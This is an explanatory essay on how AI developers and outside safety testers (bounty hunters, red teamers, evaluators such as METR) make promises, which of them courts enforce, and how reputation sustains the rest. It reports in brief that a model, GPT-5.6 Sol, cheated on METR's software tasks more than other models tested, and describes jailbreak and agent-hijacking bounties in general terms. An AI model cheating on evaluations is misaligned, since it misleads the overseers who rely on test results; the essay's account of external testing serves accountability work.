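# Trust between AI developers and outside safety testers: how reputation supports promises that courts cannot enforce

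## Who the outside testers are and what each side promises

Companies that build and release advanced AI models, known as developers or labs, rely partly on outside testers to find dangerous flaws in those models. An outside tester is anyone not on the developer's staff who does this work, such as a student looking for a security hole in the company's servers or a nonprofit measuring how long a new model can work without help. Developers offer testers money, access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and protection from lawsuits. Courts can enforce only some of those promises. For the rest, testers depend largely on the developer's wish to keep a good reputation among people whose help it will need again. Software companies and independent security researchers have had much the same arrangement for about three decades.

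### Three kinds of tester

A bounty hunter earns a reward for each valid finding under a program that a company opens to the public or to people it invites. Anthropic, for example, runs a public program through HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for many companies. Under the program's May 2026 rules, a hunter opens test accounts with a HackerOne email address, looks for a weakness in the systems on Anthropic's list, and stops as soon as she can prove that it exists. She then sends a report with steps that Anthropic's staff can repeat and a working demonstration of the attack. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days. It then decides, at its "sole discretion", whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, and nobody reported it earlier, she can expect a reward.

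Anthropic asks hunters not to tell anyone about a flaw until it has given them written confirmation. This is a strict form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed time for repair. Anthropic's own rules set no deadline for the confirmation, though they also refer hunters to HackerOne's guidelines.

Bounties for attacks on a model's safeguards tend to be more closed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) drew participants from a vetted list of biology red-teamers and from applicants. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, defined as a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the program ongoing and private and doubled the top reward. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In the original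 program it covered their prompts, the model's answers and all communication with OpenAI, so a winner may be unable to show anyone her work.

A contracted red teamer is a person or firm that a developer approaches and hires to attack its safeguards, usually under a confidentiality agreement. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work alongside its staff, using OpenAI's own models, to challenge the company's defenses. Testing a model is rather different work, which the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that represents the large developers, describes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Testers may receive a version of the model with representative safeguards, a list of known weaknesses so that they don't spend time finding them again, and an account of what the model should refuse. They write jailbreaks, try to weaken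 the model's refusals over long conversations, and look for places where its rules conflict. The work is slow and manual, and the results depend heavily on who does it. The developer uses the findings to decide whether to add safeguards. The public may eventually see a summary in the system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model and its tests.

Some people do the same work by entering a contest. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies.

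A third-party evaluator is an organization that assesses a developer's models or safety practices and reports its own conclusions. The best-known example is METR, a nonprofit, which published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR worked under a standard NDA. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR then gave the model software tasks of increasing length to find the point, measured in hours of skilled human work, at which it failed half the time.

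The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and above 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, so METR regarded neither figure as robust. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed and approved the text before METR published it.

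This was one of many evaluations by METR. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. METR takes no payment for the work, only access and free use of the models. Since October 2026 it has also had a team with employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This makes METR an embedded evaluator there, meaning that its staff work inside the developer and can see internal systems.

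### Why developers and testers want each other

Developers' staff know their models well, but they miss things because they share assumptions about where the danger lies and few of them are virologists or penetration testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case where outsiders helped. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI estimated how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outside assessors to review the method, and changed the final procedure in response to their comments. OpenAI also recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others.

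Developers also want people to believe them. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the evidence would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions. An outsider's statement that a model is safe is credible only if the outsider could have published the opposite, so a developer that keeps full control over testers gains less credibility from them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that developers still control the terms, both when they invite evaluators and when they pay them.

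What testers want varies a good deal more. Many bounty hunters want money, and the payouts have grown. Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports the new maximum for exceptional critical findings in OpenAI's security program. Evaluators care more about access and time. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), external evaluators until recently often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. That is too late to catch a model that misbehaves inside the company during development. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also found that evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time.

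Publication matters to anyone whose career or organization depends on findings that others can read. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, publishes its own report alongside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate, to keep its results from being taken out of context.

Testers may also need legal protection, because probing a company's systems can break its terms of service and perhaps the law, even with the best intentions. A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith within its rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) calls for two forms as a minimum: a legal one against lawsuits and a technical one against the loss of accounts. Researchers need the technical form too, because losing an account halfway through a study prevents them from finishing it, even if they are safe from lawsuits.

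### The promises and their order

The developer's promises and the tester's come due at different moments, and the order matters as much as the content.

| Who promises | What | When it falls due | What the other side has already given by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Access to models, tools and documents | Before and during testing | A promise of secrecy |
| Developer | Enough time to test | Before and during testing | A promise of secrecy |
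| Developer | A reward | Usually after the report, for bounties | The finding |
| Developer | Permission to publish | After the report | The finding, often with a draft |
| Developer | Repair of the flaw | After the report, sometimes long after | The finding |
| Developer | No lawsuit, ban or other retaliation | During testing and afterwards | The finding, and an account of how the tester got it |
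| Tester | Staying in scope | During testing | Permission to test, often access |
| Tester | Careful handling of data | During testing and afterwards | Permission to test, often access |
| Tester | Secrecy | From first access onward | Access and confidential information |
| Tester | Delay before publication | From the report until repair or consent | Access, but often no reward yet |

Scope means the systems and kinds of flaw that a program or agreement allows a tester to examine, and even a serious flaw outside it can earn its finder nothing. Anthropic's public bounty covers infrastructure and code, and researchers who find a jailbreak must report it to a different address. In its public Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) accepts attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attacks work at least half the time. It handles jailbreaks in occasional private campaigns.

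The developer usually acts first, by giving testers access to an unreleased model or internal documents. The testers could leak them, so the developer has to trust their promise of secrecy. It can also withdraw access later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as dependent on the developer's discretion, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the parties settle access rights before a review begins, partly so that the developer can't restrict them once an evaluator starts investigating something worrying.

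The tester tells the developer what she found before the developer decides on the reward, the repair and publication.

It is hard to see how a bounty hunter could reverse that order. A description detailed enough for the developer to judge the flaw is usually detailed enough to fix it, so she has little left to sell once the developer has read it. Anthropic's rules prevent most other approaches. The company will not reward a report that its staff can't reproduce, forbids researchers to demand payment as a condition of disclosure, and offers its safe harbor only to those who disclose unconditionally. The hunter also grants Anthropic full rights to use the report when she submits it. Much of this is reasonable, since a researcher who demands payment first looks very like an extortionist to the company. But the hunter gives up her bargaining position before anyone has named a price. If Anthropic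 tells her that somebody else reported the same flaw last week, she can't check, because she can't see the other reports.

Most of the developer's later promises are also discretionary terms, meaning that the developer itself judges whether it has kept them. OpenAI may grant smaller awards for partial jailbreaks "at our discretion". Anthropic decides for itself whether a researcher acted in good faith, and so whether the safe harbor applies. Discretion is probably unavoidable, because nobody can set prices in advance for flaws that haven't been found, and a company that had to pay for every report matching a fixed description would be overwhelmed by worthless ones. But it also means that a tester who is refused may be unable to tell whether the refusal was honest.

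It is even harder for outsiders to check whether a developer has fixed a flaw. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports and picked out 179 that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding. A developer that fixed a flaw quietly, or without naming who found it, would fail this test, so the figure does not estimate how many flaws remain open. But it does show that outsiders, including the testers, could seldom confirm from public records that the developer had acted.

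Permission to publish also comes after the work, when the evaluator submits its text for review. Evaluators and developers don't quite agree on what the review is for. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information for it to remove, but doesn't let them hide unfavorable results. OpenAI reviews and approves publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which makes it easier for the company to dispute a conclusion it dislikes.

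In an unusually frank footnote to its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report for confidential material and not judge its conclusions about safety. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion that rested on non-public information. METR said the review had not led it to change any conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The same notice about the NDA and OpenAI's approval had appeared in November 2025, above METR's evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model.

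Economists call an understanding of this sort a relational contract, meaning an agreement that people keep because each side values the future relationship more than the gain from breaking it. (English courts use the phrase in a different sense.) OpenAI wants credible evaluations of its next model and METR wants access to it, so each has something to lose by breaking the agreement. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation today relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

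The published report does not show whether OpenAI kept to the understanding out of concern for the relationship. METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol were mostly reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to block them. It would have had a much stronger reason to break the understanding if METR had concluded, a week before launch, that the model was too dangerous to release.

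## Which of these promises a court would enforce

If OpenAI had blocked a conclusion like that, METR could have sued but would probably have lost. OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors in November 2025, and if METR's terms resemble them, OpenAI has wide power over what METR may publish. Courts would be more likely to enforce some other promises, and a few bounties are probably as binding as any sale.

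### What OpenAI's testers sign

Under one contract excerpt, a tester may use its own work in research and academic publications if the use is not commercial, the text does not reveal OpenAI's confidential information, and OpenAI approves it in writing before publication. The excerpt includes no standard or deadline for that approval and no rule that silence counts as consent, although the full contract might.

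Confidential information covers almost everything a tester could write about, including the tester's own work product, anything the tester learns about OpenAI's business and technology, and the outputs of any model that the public can't yet use on the proposed publication date. Most models come out soon after testing, but the definition also covers versions and snapshots of a model, and OpenAI sometimes gives testers a version with fewer safeguards that the public will probably never get. What a tester learned from that version stays confidential after the launch. So would any findings about a model that OpenAI used internally and never released.

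The terms of the agreement are also confidential. An evaluator that accepts a harsh clause can't show it to another, so neither can easily learn whether the other got a better deal. OpenAI deserves some credit, since no tester could have published these excerpts without its permission.

Another excerpt has more generous terms, though it may come from a different contract, since it uses different names for the parties. Secrecy ends after two years except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial results from a publicly available version of the model without approval.

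OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and promises that payment never depends on the results. An agreed fee is an ordinary debt, which a court would readily enforce.

### Rewards at the company's discretion

A contract normally requires each side to commit to something. If one side stays free to do nothing, lawyers call its promise illusory, and a court won't enforce it. In *Davis v. General Foods*, a federal case from 1937, a woman offered the company a recipe idea. The company agreed to look at it on the understanding that any payment was a matter "resting solely in our discretion". She sued, alleging that the company had used the idea without paying her, and she lost.

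Bounty rules often resemble that letter. Under Apple's *Terms and Conditions*, anyone who submits a report agrees to be bound by the terms, while Apple grants awards "solely at our exclusive discretion". In its rules as of early 2025, Google called its program "experimental and discretionary" and reserved the right to cancel it at any time.

Courts treat a definite reward differently. When a company publicly offers a stated sum for a stated result, anyone who produces the result has accepted the offer, and the company owes them the money. The classic example is the English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893), in which the company had advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed. Louisa Carlill used one, caught influenza and won her case. In 2023 a federal judge in California applied similar reasoning to an employee's claim that Twitter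 had withheld a promised bonus. The judge wrote that Twitter's offer became a binding contract once the employee did what the company asked (Carrier Management, 2023). The judge was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and so took the employee's account as true.

A single program can contain both promises that a court would probably enforce and promises that it probably would not. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all ten of its questions, and smaller awards for partial wins at OpenAI's discretion. The first tester to clear all ten would have had a strong claim to the $25,000, but a tester who cleared nine would have had a much weaker claim to a smaller award, because OpenAI could choose whether to give one.

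Anthropic's public bounty is harder to classify. A report stays under the policy in force when the hunter made it, even if Anthropic later changes the rules, which suggests that hunters have some rights under the policy. But those rights may be worth little, because Anthropic alone decides what counts as a vulnerability.

Someone without a contract may still have a claim if she relied on a promise and was worse off as a result. American lawyers call this promissory estoppel. In *Ricketts v. Scothorn*, decided in Nebraska in 1898, a man gave his granddaughter a note for $2,000 so that she wouldn't have to work. She quit her job, and after his death the court made his estate pay. If a developer's published rules warn testers to expect nothing, such a claim will usually fail, because it isn't reasonable for them to rely on being paid. A tester would have a stronger claim if one of the developer's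 employees had written that her report qualified for $10,000 and she had canceled a conference talk at the employee's request. English courts would be less receptive, because they generally allow promissory estoppel only as a defense.

### How far good faith limits discretion

Once there is a contract, American courts read a duty of good faith into it, which can limit how a company uses its discretion. In *Locke v. Warner Bros.* (1997), the director Sondra Locke had a deal that let the studio reject any film she proposed. She alleged that it had decided in advance to reject all of them. A California appeals court let her claim proceed, because the studio could turn down her projects if it honestly disliked them but could not refuse to consider them. By the same logic, a tester might win if a developer's staff closed her report without reading it, but she would probably lose if they read it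 and judged the flaw trivial, even if most experts disagreed.

The duty of good faith has limits. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), another California court refused to let it override a contract that expressly allowed Warner not to market Tom Waits's recordings. Warner had guaranteed the other side a minimum payment, so the contract had value even if Warner marketed nothing. The court left an exception for cases where unlimited discretion would make the whole agreement illusory, against the parties' clear intention. A hunter could try to use this exception by arguing that, unless the company had to judge reports honestly, it gave her nothing for her work. The company would answer that it gave her permission to test, and that its rules never guaranteed a reward. It is hard to predict who would win.

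English courts go somewhat further. In *Clark v Nomura* (2000), a bank with a discretionary bonus scheme paid nothing to a trader who had earned it large profits. The judge found that no reasonable employer could have reached that decision, and awarded him £1.35 million. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a ship's engineer disappeared at sea, and his employer refused to pay a death benefit because it had concluded that he killed himself. The Supreme Court ruled for his widow, holding that a company with this kind of discretion must weigh the relevant considerations, ignore irrelevant ones and reach a rational result. If a tester's contract were under English law, a judge who applied the same test to its publication clause might well reject a refusal that OpenAI based on embarrassment alone.

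Some English judges also recognize "relational contracts" as a legal category. Economists use the term for agreements that hold without a court's help, but a judge who calls a contract relational usually goes on to enforce an unwritten duty of good faith. In *Yam Seng v International Trade Corporation* (2013), a dispute over distributing toiletries, Mr Justice Leggatt suggested that such a duty suits long-term agreements that depend on trust and close communication. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the court extended the idea to the contracts of people who ran local post offices. But the Court of Appeal refused in *Candey v Bosheh* (2022) to treat a law firm's fee agreement as relational, and a contract's express terms can exclude the duty. An evaluator that works inside a developer for years would have a decent argument that its contract is relational, but a hunter who sends in one report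 would not.

The reasoning above draws on other kinds of dispute. There seems to be no public report of a hunter suing over an unpaid bounty, although small claims and early settlements could easily have gone unnoticed. Hunters tend to complain in public instead. One researcher, who thought $50,000 was too little for finding a flaw at the cryptocurrency project Injective, posted the details in an online repository named "injective-wall-of-shame", according to Protos' *Whitehat hacker accuses Injective of ghosting after $500M bug disclosure*.

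### What a safe harbor does in law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Companies can also sue under it if an intrusion costs them enough. Since the offense depends on authorization, the owner of a computer can make a test lawful by permitting it in advance. A safe harbor may give that permission, or it may only promise that the company won't sue, which leaves prosecutors free to bring charges.

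Anthropic's safe harbor is worded as a promise not to take legal action, though a judge would probably read the invitation to test its listed systems as permission. Elazari (2018), in *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy*, argued that bounty terms often shift legal risk to hackers instead of authorizing their access. In an article for Tripwire, Elazari noted that many programs require hackers to comply with any applicable law, as Google's and Anthropic's do. That condition can be circular, because if access is illegal unless the company permits it, and the company permits only legal access, the terms don't protect the hacker.

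Permission also has to come before the access. *United States v. Sullivan*, a Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals case, involved hackers who took data from Uber and only later signed an agreement that treated their work as authorized. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe* criticizes the court for holding that a company can't authorize access retroactively. Those hackers had demanded money for stolen data, so they were not typical bounty hunters. But the rule would also affect an honest tester who goes out of scope and whom the company later forgives.

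People who jailbreak a chatbot through their own accounts face less legal risk under the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not violate the act by searching a license-plate database in exchange for money, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. A jailbreaker likewise has permission to use the model but asks it for something the terms of service forbid. The Court left open whether a contract alone, without any technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits.

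Federal prosecutors have been more definite. Under the Department of Justice's May 2022 charging policy for the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, they should decline to prosecute good-faith security research, meaning testing that is designed to avoid harm and used mainly to make the systems or their users safer. They also won't treat a breach of a website's terms of service as a crime in itself. The protection weakens if the company sends a clear written demand to stop, because prosecutors then regard the researcher as unauthorized. When it announced the policy, the department warned that calling something research was "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith, such as those who look for flaws to extort the owner.

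Nobody can enforce this policy against the government, since it expressly creates no legal rights. It also doesn't affect civil lawsuits or state computer-crime laws, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. It may not cover much of AI testers' work either. HackerOne (2024) observed that the policy concerns research for security purposes, so someone who tests a model for discrimination or toxic content may fall outside it. HackerOne has since been working on a framework for companies to offer AI researchers similar protection, according to CyberScoop.

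Copyright law poses a separate risk. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted software, and the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. The exemption for good-faith security research, last renewed in October 2024, covers devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, but it requires the owner's authorization for software on somebody else's computer. Most leading models run on servers the developer controls, so a tester who wants the exemption needs the developer's permission. In the same round, the Librarian declined to add an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption would not change.

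That control includes the power to close accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reported in 2024 that AI companies had closed researchers' accounts without warning, justification or any chance to appeal.

A developer also can't waive rights that belong to somebody else. Google tells testers that it can't authorize them to test systems run by its vendors and partners. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that a contractor runs, even those under an Anthropic domain, so a tester may not be able to tell from the web address who runs a system. The problem is harder with AI agents, which are useful mainly when they connect to other companies' services. For some of these connections, OpenAI's safety bounty requires testers to comply with the other companies' terms.

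Within those limits, a safe harbor is worth more in court than most of the developer's other promises, because a tester can benefit from it without suing. If the developer sues her, she can point to the published promise and argue that she relied on it. The developer would then have to explain why it no longer considered her research to be in good faith, and relying on its "sole determination" would look bad if it had changed its mind after she published something embarrassing.

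### Why few testers would sue

Even when a promise is binding, a judge may be unable to tell whether the developer broke it, and a lawsuit may cost the tester more than the promise was worth.

Some terms are much easier to verify than others. An expert witness could check whether an attack meets the 50% threshold in OpenAI's safety bounty by running it a few hundred times. But the expert would need the same version of the model, and OpenAI would probably have patched it by then. Another part of the program requires "plausible and material harm", and honest experts might disagree about whether a report meets that standard. A dispute over whether a report is a duplicate would be simpler, because in a lawsuit the hunter could demand the earlier report and the judge could check its date.

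A bounty hunter would need a lot of money at stake to make suing worthwhile. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, and the top reward in OpenAI's safety bounty is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. California's small-claims courts, where people appear without lawyers, hear individual claims up to $12,500, but they are little help to a hunter in another country. Tech.eu's *The bug-bounty court bringing order to DeFi* (2025) describes a private "Bug Bounty Court" set up by Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency bounties.

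If an evaluator sues to publish its findings, the model will have been on sale for months before a judge rules. A nonprofit evaluator that gives its reports away would also find it hard to show any financial loss.

| Promise | Is there a binding duty? | Could a judge tell if someone broke it? | Is it worth going to court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed fee for a contracted tester | Yes | Easily | Often |
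| Stated reward for a stated result | Probably | Usually, if the model version still exists | If the reward is large |
| Reward at sole discretion | Doubtful, and at most a duty to decide honestly | Rarely | Seldom |
| Access and time for testing | Only if the contract fixes them | Yes, if it names versions and dates | Seldom, as the launch comes first |
| Permission to publish | At most a duty to decide honestly | Only with evidence of the developer's motives | Seldom, as the launch comes first |
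| Repair of the flaw | Doubtful | With expert help | No, as the tester has lost nothing herself |
| No lawsuit against the tester | Probably | Usually, though the developer judges good faith | The tester can use it as a defense |
| The tester's secrecy | Yes | Easily, once the tester publishes | Often, for the developer |

### The tester's secrecy

A court can more easily enforce the tester's own promise of secrecy, because the contract lists what is confidential and requires written approval for publication. If she publishes without approval, the breach is public and under her name. The developer already employs lawyers, and it can ask for an injunction before the text comes out. If the material includes trade secrets, federal law also lets the developer claim damages. For a willful and malicious breach, a court can add up to twice that amount, plus legal fees.

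A tester who published without OpenAI's required review could lose in court even if she revealed nothing sensitive. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer published a book without the agency's prior review, which his contract required. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still made him hand over his profits because he had broken his promise to submit the manuscript. National security weighed heavily in that decision, and a judge might be more reluctant to silence a researcher on behalf of a private company. But the tester would have to rely on that reluctance if she skipped the review, while OpenAI could refuse approval and leave her to seek legal help.

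A developer might still choose not to sue. A lawsuit against a safety researcher would draw attention to the findings the developer wanted to suppress, and other testers would hear about the lawsuit before they signed their own agreements.

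## When keeping an unenforceable promise pays

Developers keep many promises that no tester would sue over. The economic theory of relational contracts explains this by comparing what a company saves today by breaking its word with the future business it would lose. Economists write this comparison as an inequality called the self-enforcement condition. Anyone with a few rough numbers can use it to estimate how large a promise a developer can credibly make, and to which testers.

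### Where the theory came from

Lawyers described the behavior before economists modeled it. In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) reported that many American firms did business with each other on loosely specified legal terms. As Malcomson (2010) recounts in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, a survey of the field, a buyer would order goods on a form with its own standard terms, the supplier would acknowledge the order on a form with different terms, and nobody would try to reconcile the two. This worried lawyers, including some of the firms' own, but the purchasing agents thought the companies would work something out because they did so much business together. One agent said that nobody who wants to stay in business runs to lawyers, "because one must behave decently".

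The agent was giving two reasons at once, and economists have mostly studied the wish to stay in business. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when repeat custom is enough to keep a seller honest. They concluded that the price must be far enough above cost that a seller who cheats loses future profits worth more than the one-time gain. A seller who barely breaks even has no such profits to lose. In a bounty program the developer is the buyer, but the same reasoning applies. It has to benefit enough from the deals it honors to care about losing future ones.

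Later work dealt with promises that only the two parties can judge. According to Watson's *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (2021), a 1987 paper by Bull distinguished what courts and other outsiders enforce from what the parties must enforce themselves. In 1989 MacLeod and Malcomson modeled a job in which a court can check whether a firm employed someone, but not how well she worked. The firm can still promise her a bonus for good work. As Malcomson restates their result in the survey, the promise holds exactly when the two sides' combined gain from continuing to work together is at least as large as the temptation to cheat.

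Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) showed that the best agreement of this kind can often use the same terms in every period. Because the terms repeat, the whole condition fits on one line.

### Levin's condition

The condition concerns discretionary payments, meaning those that no court would order:

largest payment − smallest payment ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (s − s̄)

The left side is the spread of the payments. A program that pays $25,000 for a valid report and nothing for an invalid one has a spread of $25,000. On the right, s is the joint surplus per period, the value the developer and the tester create by working together minus the cost of the work. The fallback surplus, s̄, is what the two would make in total if they stopped dealing with each other. So s − s̄ is what the pair would lose each period by breaking up.

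The weight on the next encounter, δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a dollar that a company expects to gain at the next encounter is worth 90 cents to it now. The encounter after that has a weight of δ², the next one δ³, and so on, and all these weights, including the first, add up to δ/(1 − δ). All future encounters together are therefore worth as much as one encounter today if δ is 0.5, nine if it is 0.9, and 19 if it is 0.95.

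For a large company, δ is below 1 mainly because the hunter might find other work or the developer might close its program, and then there would be no next report. Economists often describe δ as patience, but patience has little effect here. If a hunter sends one report a month and the company discounts the future at 10% a year, discounting alone would put δ at about 0.99.

### A developer and a bounty hunter

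Levin counts both sides' gains because either side can pay the other. A tester who gains a lot from the relationship could pay the developer a fee for each engagement, which would give the developer more to lose by cheating. But bounty hunters don't pay developers for permission to report bugs, so only the developer's own gain gives it a reason to keep its promise, and the condition for a bounty is stricter.

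A report is worth v to the developer, and the bounty is b. The developer's fallback, o, is what it would get per encounter without the hunter, for instance from flaws its own staff would find. Suppose the hunter leaves for good if the developer cheats her.

1. The hunter has already sent her report, so the developer has v whether or not it pays.
2. If it pays, it gives up b today and earns v − b at each later encounter. In today's terms, it ends up with v − b + δ/(1 − δ) × (v − b).
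3. If it refuses, it keeps b today and gets only its fallback from then on, for a total of v + δ/(1 − δ) × o.
4. Paying is at least as good as refusing if b ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (v − b − o).

The left side of the last line is what the developer saves by cheating, and the right side is the future gain it loses. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives b ≤ δ × (v − o). The largest bounty that a purely selfish developer will reliably pay is therefore δ times the report's value above the fallback.

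Suppose a report is worth $60,000 to the developer, the bounty is $25,000, and the fallback is worth $15,000. Each honored deal leaves the developer $20,000 better off than its fallback would. Refusing to pay saves $25,000, so the developer pays only if 25 ≤ 20 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ must be at least 0.56.

A regular who sends reports every few weeks passes that test easily, but a student who found one flaw during the summer holidays does not. If her δ is 0.2, the fraction δ/(1 − δ) is 0.25, and she can threaten the developer with a loss of only $5,000. That is too little to make the $25,000 promise credible, though other hunters may hear how the developer treated her. The developer would have a selfish reason to pay her up to $9,000, which is 0.2 times the $45,000 gap between the report's value and the fallback. So she might do better with a program that promises $9,000 than with one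 that promises $25,000.

Changing the invented numbers shows which of them matter most:

| Case | Report's value | Fallback | Bounty | Gain per honored deal | Smallest δ at which the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | 0.56 |
| No fallback at all | $60,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $35,000 | 0.42 |
| Good in-house testing | $60,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | 0.83 |
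| Very good in-house testing | $60,000 | $35,000 | $25,000 | $0 | None below 1 |
| Smaller bounty | $60,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 | 0.22 |
| Larger bounty | $60,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | 0.89 |

A larger bounty weakens the promise in two ways, because the developer saves more by cheating today and earns less from each later deal. If hunters pushed the bounty up to $45,000, they would capture the whole gain from working together, and the developer would have no selfish reason to pay them. The developer, as the buyer, needs a margin on later deals to have a selfish reason to keep its promise, just as the seller does in Klein and Leffler.

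Better in-house testing raises the developer's fallback without anyone intending to cheat, and once the fallback reaches $35,000 in this example, no δ is high enough to make keeping the promise pay. Testers usually can't see this happening. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyzes a company that alone knows how good its fallback is. If the company also has the bargaining power, it has reason to understate its fallback, because people try harder for a partner who seems to need them. It then has reason to break its promises. A developer's public claims that it depends on outside testers are therefore weak evidence that it does.

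Levin's two-sided condition would be easier to meet. Suppose each report costs the hunter $10,000 of her time, leaving her $15,000 when the developer pays. The pair's joint gain is then $35,000 per report, and a δ of 0.42 would be enough. But the developer would have to receive her $15,000 as well, for example as an entry fee, and a hunter would be unwise to pay one to a company she didn't yet trust.

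### Refusals that the hunter can't check

The example also assumes that the hunter knows when the developer has cheated her, but often she doesn't, for example when it rejects her report as a duplicate. In Malcomson's basic model, the buyer catches a cheating supplier only some of the time, which makes cheating more tempting. Likewise, if the hunter recognizes only half of the developer's dishonest refusals, each one puts on average only half as much future business at risk, and the smallest sufficient δ rises from 0.56 to 0.71. If she recognizes one in five, it rises to 0.86.

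She could instead leave after every refusal, honest or not. Levin found that when performance measures are subjective, the best available contracts end the relationship after poor performance. A developer that loses a good hunter each time it rejects a report has less reason to reject one falsely. But some useful relationships would end even though nobody cheated, and a hunter who sent many weak reports would soon have no developers left to work with.

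A known end date is even worse, because if both sides know that this is the last report, δ is zero and no discretionary payment is credible. By this reasoning, OpenAI made its discretionary awards more credible when it turned its biology bounty into an ongoing program in July 2026, provided it invites the same people back.

### Kenyan rose exporters in 2008

It is hard to check whether real companies behave this way, because the value of a relationship can't be observed directly. *The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) estimates it for Kenyan rose exporters. These firms can sell at the Dutch flower auctions, which certify quality and enforce payment, or directly to foreign wholesalers. Direct sales have much the same weakness as a bounty program, because the buyer receives the roses first and can then refuse to pay, claiming that they arrived in poor condition. Of 74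 producers surveyed, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those 32 had anything in writing about volumes, quality and delivery schedules.

The researchers used customs records to study 189 established relationships between rose exporters and wholesalers. Around Valentine's Day, auction prices jump while prices in direct relationships stay fairly steady. An exporter could then earn more by sending a wholesaler's roses to auction, and a wholesaler could gain by taking the roses and not paying. Together, these temptations equal the auction value of the roses. If neither side gives in, the relationship must be worth at least that much to the two of them combined. Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships*, the researchers' own summary, describes a relationship as worth the biggest temptation it can withstand. The average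 relationship was worth at least 3.84 times its average weekly revenue.

The study also tested whether the condition limits trade. If relationships are already at their limit, an unexpected 10% rise in the auction price should make the two sides cut the quantity by 10%, so that the total temptation stays the same. The estimated cut was about 9.4%, close to the prediction, but the data are compatible with a cut of anywhere from about 2% to 17%. Alternative versions of the test gave cuts of roughly 8% and 12%.

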